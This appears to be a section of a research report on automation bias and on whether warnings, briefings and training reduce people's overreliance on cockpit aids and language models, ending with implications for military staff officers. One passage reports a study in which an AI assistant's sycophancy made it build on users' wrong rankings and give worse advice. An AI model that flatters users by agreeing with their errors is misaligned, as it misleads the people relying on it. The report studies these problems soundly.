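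## Why instruction changed so little

Telling people that an aid can fail helps only if they do not already know it. Skitka's students knew because the experimenters had warned them, and those in the baseline experiment even underestimated the aid's reliability. The airline pilots also agreed that an alert alone did not prove there was a fire. So ignorance explains little of what happened in these experiments.

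People who knew the aid could be wrong might still have followed a wrong directive because they did not look at the gauges, or because they looked but gave them too little weight.

### Choices with both sources in view

To separate these possibilities, Skitka gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. The text described both readings and stated how reliable each source was, so students couldn't miss the gauge readings. If they still favoured the computer, they were discounting the gauges. Otherwise, the commission errors on W/PANES probably came from not looking at the gauges.

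She modelled the aircraft scenario on the engine-fire simulation of 1992. The student imagines hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of computer reliability (50%, 80% or 90%), gauge reliability (the same three values) and distance to the airport (near or far). Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges −1, so a student with no preference would average zero.

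In the car scenario, a driver must decide whether to stop because of a possible engine fault or keep driving home. In the nuclear scenario, a shift supervisor must decide whether to shut down a reactor that may be overheating. A shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. In each study, the computer recommended action and the gauges showed nothing wrong for half the students, while for the other half the gauges indicated a problem and the computer found none.

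| Scenario | Students | Average score | Share of choices that followed the computer | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 46% to 55% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% | 43% to 56% |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 52% | 44% to 60% |

The last two columns are calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Skitka gives. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a strong general preference for the computer, which counts against the idea that people defer to computers as authorities. In the aircraft scenario, most students followed whichever source was more reliable, however far away the airport was.

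Students differed even though their average score was zero. In the aircraft study, the scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka took this as a sign that some people consistently prefer computers and others gauges. But the students may have shown a preference only when the two sources were equally reliable, which was true of 6 of the 18 choices. A student who otherwise followed the better source would score +0.33 (6/18) by always choosing the computer in those ties, or −0.33 by always choosing the gauges. If that is what the students did, their preferences would not explain the errors on W/PANES, where the gauges were always the better source.

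Skitka also looked for personality traits that might identify people prone to automation bias. Students who followed the computer more often were more closed-minded in the aircraft study, less tolerant of ambiguity in the car study, and more fond of order in the nuclear study. Each correlation was weak, at about 0.26, and none appeared in more than one study. She tested so many traits that chance alone would often produce one such result per study. These findings therefore give trainers no useful way to choose whom to train.

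Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they see. She found this encouraging because she thought discounting other information would be very hard to correct. But her car and nuclear studies contain evidence against such a firm conclusion.

In both scenarios, students tended to choose action over inaction, whichever source recommended it. In the nuclear scenario, they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges recommended one. In the car scenario, they preferred stopping in a safe neighbourhood but showed no such preference in a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky.

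This may have been good judgment, though Skitka calls it a bias towards action. Suppose there was a 50% chance of overheating before either source gave a reading. The computer, which is right 80% of the time, reports overheating, and the gauges, which are right 90% of the time, show none. If their errors are independent, the chance that the reactor is overheating is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A supervisor who shuts down the reactor at that risk is hardly being careless, even though the gauges are more reliable than the computer.

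On W/PANES, the aid's wrong directives also recommended an action, often when the gauges implied that none was necessary. This most closely matches the half of the car and nuclear studies in which the computer recommended action. In that half, students who had seen both sources sided with the computer more often than not. They would also have sided with a gauge that indicated a need for action, so they were not favouring automation as such. But a student on W/PANES could have seen a normal gauge and pressed the button anyway because pressing it seemed harmless, and looking at the gauge more often would not have helped that student. The comparison is limited because the W/PANES gauges were always right and those in the scenarios were not.

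The scenarios were also much easier than the task they were meant to explain. Students faced no consequences for a bad choice, had no moving target to track, and had not just watched the computer give dozens of correct directives. Above all, they read that they had checked the gauges and what the gauges showed. A person at a real display has to look at the right place, take in the reading and notice that it contradicts the aid. The scenarios removed these steps, so they could not be used to test whether people fail at one of them.

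### Looking without registering

The life-support experiments in Berlin recorded which readings people opened, and they show that looking at a reading is often not enough. In the first experiment of their 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students manage faults in the simulated spacecraft. Fourteen worked manually throughout, and the other 42 each had one of three aids that diagnosed faults. One aid only diagnosed them, another also listed the steps to take, and the third carried out the steps once the student agreed.

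The experimenters warned the students who had an aid that its diagnoses would not always be right and told them to check each one before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours, followed by a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify. Error rates for the three kinds of aid ranged from 36% to 50%, a difference too small to be meaningful in groups of 14.

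Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. (Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the share as half.) The other seven had skipped at least one. An order that made everyone open every necessary reading would therefore have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors, reducing the error rate from 43% to no less than 26%. It would have prevented fewer if some of those seven had opened the readings and still missed what they showed.

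Most of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis probably did not notice that the readings contradicted it. While the aid was right, they spent about as long on each reading as the students who later caught the error. When the wrong diagnosis came, the students who caught it spent longer on each reading, but the 11 spent no longer than usual. If they had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid, they would probably have hesitated.

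This is an inference, and the timing could be misleading. The students who caught the error may have slowed down because they had already noticed it, so their longer looks do not show that slowing down would have helped the others. A student who trusted the aid completely might also dismiss a contrary reading immediately. In a follow-up experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs of all three problems: incomplete checks, deliberate discounting of contrary information, and a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open a reading without taking in what it means. That experiment appears to have included the 88 students described earlier, of whom only 11 followed the final wrong diagnosis, so it cannot show how common each problem is.

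Telling people to verify a diagnosis does not help those who open the tank level and flow rate without registering what they show, because as far as they can tell, they have already checked. After many correct diagnoses, opening the readings may become a routine step before ordering the repair rather than a test of the diagnosis. A stricter instruction would make students open more readings, but to change the result, it would probably have to change what they do with each one, for example by having them predict what it should show before they open it. None of these experiments included such an instruction.

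Failing to look was a much bigger problem in the missed-alarm experiment. Bahner and colleagues report that only about 20% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, probably 3 of the 17, had opened everything they needed. If an order had made the others check fully, and they had understood what they saw, the error rate could have fallen from 74% to 13%. Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted readings, but the students in the two experiments also seem to have checked very differently. Those in the 2012 experiment were already opening 93.5% of the necessary readings, so there was little for an order to improve. The effect of an order to verify depends on how well people check without one, which the W/PANES experiments did not measure for the students who received the briefing.

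### Why missed events are harder to prevent

The error briefing had no detectable effect on omission errors, probably in part because a missed event, unlike a wrong directive, gives people no cue to check. Missed events also take more work to catch. In the baseline experiment, the aid displayed 94 messages, of which six were wrong. A student who wanted to catch all six had to make 94 checks, or about 16 for each wrong directive. To catch the six events that the aid missed, the student had to keep scanning. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, so the student had to look at the gauges at least that often, or about 400 times in a 67-minute session, which is about 67 looks for each missed event. This estimate is rough, because the ten-second limit did not apply to waypoints on the map and a student might notice a red gauge out of the corner of an eye. But the instruction to watch the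 displays asked for far more work than the instruction to check each message.

*The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary from the University of Chichester, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible, however important the task. If so, no briefing could eliminate omission errors. The commentary draws on existing research rather than new data, and the limit it describes cannot fully explain why instruction changed so little. Skitka's students without an aid missed only 3% of the same six events in sessions of the same length, so people can watch four gauges and a map for an hour when they have to.

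The aid made each look less likely to reveal something new. Without it, a student would have found about 100 events that needed a response in the 400 looks, or one in every four looks. The aid announced nearly every event, so a student who kept scanning would find something new only about once in 11 minutes. People tend to give up a habit that so rarely produces anything, whatever the experimenter said at the start. This explanation is also an inference, because nobody tracked the students' eyes.

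Researchers disagree about how closely omission and commission errors are related. Skitka concluded from the scenario studies that both come from lapses in vigilance and are more alike than different. Bahner and colleagues concluded that they are independent, because exposure to missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors, and students who made one kind were no more likely than others to make the other. With only 23 students, however, they could have missed a fairly strong connection. The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because both errors can come from not looking, even if people have different reasons for not looking at a silent system and not checking a diagnosis.

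Omission errors may resist instruction, but commission errors were more common. In both W/PANES experiments, students followed wrong directives more often than they missed unannounced events. When an event is unannounced, people have only their own scanning to rely on. A wrong directive also pushes them towards the wrong response, which may be why commission errors are more frequent.

### When rare checking is rational

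In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to counting every failure to check as a mistake, as this report has so far. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them in a discussion of safety investigations as writing that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several instruments cannot watch them all at once, so even one who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A missed signal therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often.

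Suppose an aid is right with probability r, an undetected error causes a loss of L, and a check causes a loss of c but always reveals an error. Someone who never checks loses (1 − r) × L per output on average, and someone who always checks loses c, so here a person "should" check when (1 − r) × L exceeds c.

- **At r = 0.94**, as on W/PANES, checking pays if an error costs more than about 17 times as much as a check (1 ÷ 0.06). If a check takes two seconds, the error has to cost the equivalent of more than 33 seconds.
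- **At r = 0.999**, an error has to cost more than 1,000 times as much as a check. For a two-second check, that is more than 33 minutes.

Checking is less useful to people who look at information without registering it. If they notice only half of the contradictions they look at, an error has to be twice as bad before checking is worthwhile. That means about 33 times as bad as the effort of a check on W/PANES, and 2,000 times as bad with the more reliable aid.

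The rule helps explain why some remedies worked better than others. An order to verify does not change the aid's reliability, the consequences of an error, or the effort of checking, so people who have judged that checking is not worthwhile have no new reason to do it. Students made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, which gave them more to lose from an error, but not when they were accountable for tracking, which gave them more to lose by looking away from the target.

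Experience with a very reliable aid may also work against an instruction to check it. Someone who checks 500 outputs of an aid that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 61% chance of finding no errors. If they find none, the checks will seem to have achieved nothing, even if a single error would be serious enough to justify them all.

Rational neglect fits some of the evidence better than the rest. It cannot explain why pilots shut down a healthy engine, since looking at five indicators takes seconds and the decision was among the most serious they could make. It also fits Skitka's students rather poorly. They believed that the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, so by their own estimate checking was worthwhile if an error was only about six times as bad as the effort of glancing at a gauge. Any attention they saved also did not improve their tracking. But an error on W/PANES had no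 consequences for a student outside the experiment, so students may have felt that avoiding one was not worth even six glances.

In the life-support simulation, people did seem to check less when checking took more effort. Students in the 2012 experiment completed 97.6% of the check when a diagnosis needed only two readings to confirm it, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to distinguish between two possible faults. Students whose aid would carry out the repair by itself were the most likely to skip those interventions. They seem to have used the saved effort elsewhere, because they quickly became better at recording a reading on time and reported a lighter workload.

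In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey replied to the objection by accepting that a missed failure doesn't establish complacency by itself, but they argued that the Berlin experiments had met Moray and Inagaki's standard. The researchers there had listed the readings that people needed to confirm a diagnosis and shown that many opened too few. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers infer carelessness from bad luck, but a weaker one to the argument that checking may not be worth the trouble, because the list shows only which readings people needed.

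In the 2012 experiment, checking the aid's diagnoses may not have been worth the time. A wrong repair order added at least 60 seconds, because the fault remained and the student had to control the system by hand until a second repair was complete. If the whole delay was 90 seconds and the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, a check saved less than five seconds on average. Opening and reading up to four displays probably took longer than that. Measured by time alone, the students checked too much. They presumably did so because the experimenter had told them to, or because they treated the spacecraft as if lives depended on it. In a real spacecraft, the loss from a wrong repair would be far larger, and a full check would easily be worth the time.

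*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a simulated flight with one automated task. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had higher monitoring costs. This supports Parasuraman and Manzey, since it suggests that these people monitored inefficiently and were not just unlucky. But the best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas reliability matters a great deal in the simple rule above. Whether people check too rarely depends heavily on the costs that researchers choose, and nobody has measured how much an error mattered to the students and pilots in these experiments.

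### Short briefings and small samples

The instruction may simply have been too slight to change much. Skitka's students had only five minutes of practice after the error briefing, and during the trials they could make the errors they had heard about without finding out. They had little chance to connect the warning with their own behaviour, unlike the Berlin students who experienced missed alarms in training and received feedback on them.

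Longer training may not work better. An hour of practice made no difference in the 2001 experiment by Singh and colleagues, though participants practiced the task rather than finding the automation's errors. No experiment described here compared short and long versions of the same error briefing, so nobody knows how much the briefing's length contributed to the disappointing result.

The small samples also leave it unclear how much there is to explain. Instruction fairly clearly reduced students' commission errors, and it is reasonable to ask why they fell by only a third. But the researchers would probably have missed an equally large benefit for students' omission errors or for airline crews, so the experiments do not establish that instruction failed in those cases. If it did, missing cues, inattentive checking and rational neglect would all help to explain why.

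## Trials of warnings and training for users of language models

Since about 2024, researchers have tested similar remedies on people who use language models. They warn or train some participants, then show everyone a mix of right and wrong outputs. Several of these experiments recorded how often people rejected correct advice, which Skitka did not report for the students who received the error briefing. Checking a language model's answer is also harder, because users usually have to look it up or work it out, while students on W/PANES could compare the aid with a gauge that was always right.

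### Counting both kinds of mistake

Measuring calibrated reliance requires both the share of wrong outputs that people accept, often called overreliance, and the share of right outputs that they reject, often called underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who search for information with conversational agents, notes that underreliance has received less study but can do as much harm.

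Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a warning changes how one user treats them:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Right answers rejected | 9 of 90 (10%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Total mistakes | 15 | 30 |

The warning doubles the user's total mistakes, but a researcher who counted only the wrong answers accepted would conclude that it had halved the problem. It prevents the user from accepting three wrong answers but leads them to reject 18 more right ones, so it would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were more than six times as bad as rejecting a right one.

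The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. If 50 of the 100 answers were wrong and the user behaved the same way, the warning would reduce total mistakes from 35 to 30. Experimenters often make about half of the outputs wrong because they need enough errors to analyse. A remedy that only makes people more sceptical can therefore reduce mistakes in an experiment but increase them with a model that is usually right.

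Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine the two rates by dividing the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often, and a higher ratio is better. But in the example above, the ratio would rise from 1.5 (90% ÷ 60%) to 2.3 (70% ÷ 30%) while the total number of mistakes doubled, so the ratio is useful only alongside the two rates.

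### Short warnings

The simplest remedy is a written warning beside the output. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested one on 419 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 answers to general-knowledge questions, all written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Six answers were true, six contained a minor fabrication and six a major one. In one set, the minor version changed a colour from white to pale violet, and the major version changed it to neon green. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

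The notice raised the share of minor fabrications that people rated as inaccurate from 25% to 32%, and the share of major ones from 48% to 57%. Their ratings of the true answers barely changed, averaging 3.98 without the notice and 4.00 with it on a five-point scale. The notice therefore made people slightly better at telling true answers from false ones, not just more suspicious. Even with the notice, they caught fewer minor fabrications than the 40% they would have caught by choosing ratings at random.

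The participants only had to rate the answers, not use them. The notice made them more likely to click "dislike" on false answers but had no significant effect on how many they liked or said they would share. Changing what people believe about an output may therefore not change what they do with it.

Bo and her colleagues used a task closer to a real decision. They gave 400 online workers two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and then answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers. On the LSAT questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

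The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the advice. One was plain. Another ended with a disclaimer reminding the reader to verify the information. A third highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. The fourth gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so the reader had to work it out.

| Version of the LSAT advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Mistakes per 100 if half the advice is wrong | Mistakes per 100 if a tenth is wrong |
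|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 45 | 36 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 37 | 31 |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 43 | 47 |
| Answer implied | 37% | 42% | 40 | 42 |

The last two columns are calculated from the rates, assuming people would behave the same way with a better model. All the figures cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, because reliance can't be measured when the two agree.

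With highlighting, the share of wrong advice that people accepted fell by 18 percentage points, but they also seem to have rejected more of the right advice. If so, they would have made more mistakes than with plain advice when using a model that is usually right. This is uncertain because the increase in rejections could have been due to chance. The disclaimer was the only version that improved both rates.

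The evidence for the disclaimer is weaker than the table suggests. Neither rate differed significantly from the plain version; only the ratio of the two did (1.62 against 1.17, p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues compared that ratio 12 times, testing each of three remedies once on the LSAT and under three definitions of reliance on the jars, and this was the only significant result. Even if none of the remedies worked, 12 comparisons would produce 0.6 significant results on average. On the jars, if moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as accepting it, people with the disclaimer accepted less harmful advice (53% against 61%) but rejected more helpful advice (26% against 20%). Neither difference was significant.

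Accepting wrong advice also reduced accuracy on the LSAT less than the rates suggest. Participants were right only 36% of the time on their own, so many who accepted wrong advice swapped one wrong answer for another. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the plain version and any of the others.

Giving people something to check may work better than reminding them to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found, in an experiment with 308 people, that participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources are the closest equivalent to a pilot's gauges, though users still have to open and read them.

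### A text about how ChatGPT works

An instructional text is closer to Skitka's error briefing because it explains why the errors happen. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen students, chosen at random, read that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of a text. They also read about its limitations and risks and how to use it wisely, and saw screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The full text took about three and a half minutes longer to read.

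The students then solved eight mathematics puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of a recommendation from GPT-4o, and four of the eight recommendations were wrong. Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group. Because there were so few students, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 27 percentage points fewer to 13 more. Students who had read the full text also rejected 36.8% of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Per student, the full text prevented about 0.3 acceptances of wrong recommendations and caused about 0.7 rejections of right ones.

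Other results in the experiment suggest that the text made students more hesitant but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Those who read it spent no longer on their decisions than the control group and did not report knowing significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations. Across both groups, students who took longer over wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over right ones rejected more, so time spent thinking seems to have been linked to doubt in general.

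Students who rejected a wrong recommendation also had to find the correct answer using only their own mathematics. They did so in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), when guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25%. Overall, the students answered 43% of the puzzles correctly, but they would have scored 50% by accepting every recommendation. The design slightly exaggerates this gap, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options once a student had rejected it, so a student who rejected a correct answer could not then reach the same answer independently.

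Puppart and Aru excluded five students for reading the full text in under 30 seconds. They applied this rule to only one group and may have removed its least attentive members, which, if anything, should have made the text look more effective. They contrast their result with two earlier experiments on other AI systems, by Chiang and Yin (2021) and by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which short texts reduced overreliance. The results may differ because of the systems, the wording or the small Estonian sample.

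### Practice in questioning a model

Practice might teach people which outputs to doubt, whereas a written warning makes them doubt everything. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, and the pupils discussed common problems in the models' outputs. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, sent it to a model, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. The exercises did not resemble the later test.

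Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers, but nobody told the pupils this. The analysis covers 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
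| Incomplete prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Complete prompts rejected | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The first two rows concern prompts rather than outputs, but they correspond to the two rates of calibrated reliance. The pupils from the workshop accepted significantly fewer incomplete prompts and did not reject significantly more complete ones. This suggests that they had become more discerning, but a direct test found no significant difference in the workshop's effect on the two kinds of prompt, so general caution could still explain part of the result.

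The follow-up questions are better evidence of a useful skill. Even after accepting a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop were twice as likely to ask the chatbot for more. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop made pupils more likely to act on problems they noticed. If so, practice may help with a weakness seen in the Berlin experiments, where people opened the right readings but went on as before.

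The researchers could not randomly assign pupils to the workshop. They assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed in scientific ability or in how they were taught. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop group would have looked better for that reason alone. The final scores differed by only about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which a modest difference between classes could produce.

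Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Cockpit aids do not have this problem. Sixty people ranked items in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who began with poorer rankings received poorer advice, apparently because the assistant built on their mistakes. Some participants then received general training in writing prompts, and others received training focused on sycophancy.

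The focused training significantly improved the advice by making the assistant less likely to copy a user's wrong ranking, but some errors still carried over. Someone who writes a better prompt can prevent the wrong output from appearing, whereas Skitka's briefing could change only how students responded to a wrong directive. The experiment also shows why asking the model is a poor way to verify one's own view. Unlike an engine gauge's reading, which doesn't depend on what the pilot believes, the model's agreement may contain no independent information.

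### Physicians who had all taken a course

In the best-known recent trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. The course covered the models' capabilities, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. The recommendations were all free of errors for half the physicians, but for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

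Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the quality of the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

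These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss of reasoning quality on those cases was about 28 points, twice the overall figure. Under the same assumption, the first-choice diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases with errors, so the physicians either resisted many of the errors or never saw them. NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

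The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to automation bias. It can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it and the researchers randomised only the errors. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 physicians, has the same limitation because all of them had received AI training.

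The 14-point difference measures more than automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice, which probably raised its scores. The difference therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects, as the unaided students did in the W/PANES baseline experiment.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians, all with AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were wrong. A randomly assigned half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and for each recommendation they saw an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light based on the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points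 higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The light indicated which recommendations to doubt, unlike the word "Verify" on W/PANES. It may have prompted physicians to check, but they may also have deferred to the light as they would otherwise have deferred to ChatGPT. The average score does not distinguish between these possibilities or show whether physicians rejected correct recommendations that had a red light. Automation bias could easily reappear when all the models make the same mistake and the light is green.

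Medical knowledge may protect physicians from wrong AI advice more than knowledge about AI does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more radiology training seemed much less vulnerable to misleading estimates (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was tiny and training levels were not assigned, but the result agrees with earlier signs that people reject wrong advice when they know the subject.

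Researchers could test the 20-hour course by randomly offering it to half the physicians now and the rest later, then giving everyone the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. If scores varied as much as they did in the 2026 trial, about 115 physicians would give an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point benefit. Almost exactly that many took part in the two trials by Qazi's group.

### What the model leaves out

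None of these trials counted omission errors. In each, the model produced something wrong and the researchers recorded whether people accepted it, which corresponds to a commission error. A person who reads a model's summary of a long report makes an omission error by not noticing that the summary left out an important fact. The summary may contain no false statements, so the reader has no specific statement to doubt.

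The two-rate measure misses omissions because accepting an accurate but incomplete summary counts as a correct decision. The scoring in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues may have captured some omissions indirectly. Assessors gave credit for listing other possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, so a physician who relied on incomplete advice could have lost marks. But the researchers did not report these losses separately from the effects of wrong statements.

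The French workshop came closest to testing whether training helps people notice missing information. Clerc and colleagues describe its suggested prompts as a test of this, and the trained pupils accepted fewer of the incomplete ones. But the information was missing from the prompts, and the pupils had the full problem on paper in front of them. Noticing that a model's summary has left out one paragraph of a 50-page report is much harder, because the reader must go back to the report, which the summary was meant to save them from reading.

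Researchers could measure omission errors by adapting the W/PANES baseline experiment. They would give two groups the same documents and give one group a language model's summary as well, after removing from the summary a fact that should change the decision. The difference in how often the two groups missed that fact would show how many omissions the summary caused. Warning half of the group with the summary would test whether a warning reduces these omissions.

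### Comparison with the cockpit experiments

After a warning, people still accepted a large share of wrong advice, and that share was similar in the old and new experiments. Skitka's students followed 43% of wrong directives after the error briefing, down from 64%. The LSAT participants accepted 44% with a disclaimer, down from 56%, and the Estonian students accepted 49% after the text, compared with 56% without it. The figures are close partly by luck, because the tasks have little in common and the researchers could have chosen easier or harder errors.

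The W/PANES briefing left open whether students became more discerning or only more hesitant, and the newer trials had mixed results on this question. The text about ChatGPT increased hesitancy, while the notice in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues helped people to doubt false answers without doubting true ones. This may be because many of the fabrications were absurd enough for people to recognise once they paid attention, whereas the puzzles required real work. A warning can only prompt people to use knowledge they already have.

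A simple reminder did at least as well as the more elaborate remedies in the LSAT task, but the "Verify" prompt on W/PANES had no detectable effect. Repetition may explain the difference, since the LSAT participants saw four pieces of advice in about ten minutes, whereas the W/PANES students saw dozens of directives while tracking a moving target. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect with long use, as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Their participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them think harder about it than someone who starts by asking the model would.

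Giving people more to lose from an error seems to help somewhat in both settings. Students on the flight task made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people used a language model that was usually wrong. Financial incentives raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%. People without the model scored 27%, so the incentives recovered about two-fifths of the lost accuracy.

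The newer evidence on professionals is weaker in one respect than the experiment with airline crews, because the trials with physicians trained everyone instead of comparing trained and untrained participants. The trials still show that professionals remain vulnerable to automation bias even when they are free to ignore the advice and have other sources available, which is consistent with the behavior of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine.

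It is also unclear whether language models make automation bias worse than older aids did. A cockpit aid displays a short message, while a language model can give a fluent, confident argument for its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this fluency increases the bias, but identifies no study that tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving people the same wrong answer, either as a bare statement or with a fluent argument, and comparing how many accept it.

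## What the results imply for briefing staff officers

No published experiment appears to have given staff officers an error briefing and measured how many mistakes they made afterward when using a language model. The best evidence on briefings still comes from students tested on W/PANES, and it applies to staff officers only to the extent that their tasks resemble the students'.

### How an officer's task differs from W/PANES

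The most obvious difference is time, since students on W/PANES had seconds to respond and a staff has hours. Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division wrote for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, about their brigade's use of AI tools to write three operations orders during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Each order took about 23 hours. A briefing is more likely to work with that much time, because an officer can compare the draft with its source documents and colleagues can catch what the officer overlooks.

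The advantage shrinks if a headquarters uses the time saved to produce more plans. In a US Air Force experiment reported by Breaking Defense (2025), AI tools generated ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. If each took five minutes to check, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write their three.

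Officers also have nothing like the gauges, which students knew were always right. A bridge's capacity may come from an old database, a map or an engineer's estimate. Suppose a model's figures are right 95% of the time, the database's are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the model will be right about twice as often as the database (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, against 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045). An officer who finds a disagreement therefore knows only that someone should inspect the bridge. This makes a briefing less likely to work, especially if it doesn't cover what to do when sources conflict.

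The aid on W/PANES failed in two known ways, and it was obvious where to check for each, but a language model's errors can be anywhere in a fluent document. The Fort Polk staff found wrong unit names, phase lines (lines on a map that coordinate movement) in the wrong order, invented names for boundaries and other control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. If an order contained 200 checkable statements, checking them all at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours. Most officers will check only some of them, whatever they are told, which is another reason against a general briefing. A briefing that listed the errors a unit had already encountered would give officers a better idea of where to start.

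No one can tell an officer how often the model will be wrong, because its error rate varies with the task, the documents and the version of the model. The aid in the briefing experiment failed often enough for students to see why the warning mattered. If errors are rare, the effect of a briefing will probably fade. A headquarters could estimate its own error rate by checking a random sample of the model's statements. If a sample of 150 contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 2%.

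### Military experiments with simpler aids

In 2007, Rovira and colleagues tested people on a simulated battlefield task in which they matched friendly units to enemy targets. People were 89% accurate without an aid but only 70% accurate when an aid gave them wrong advice. The experiment shows that automation bias extends to military decisions, but it did not test a briefing.

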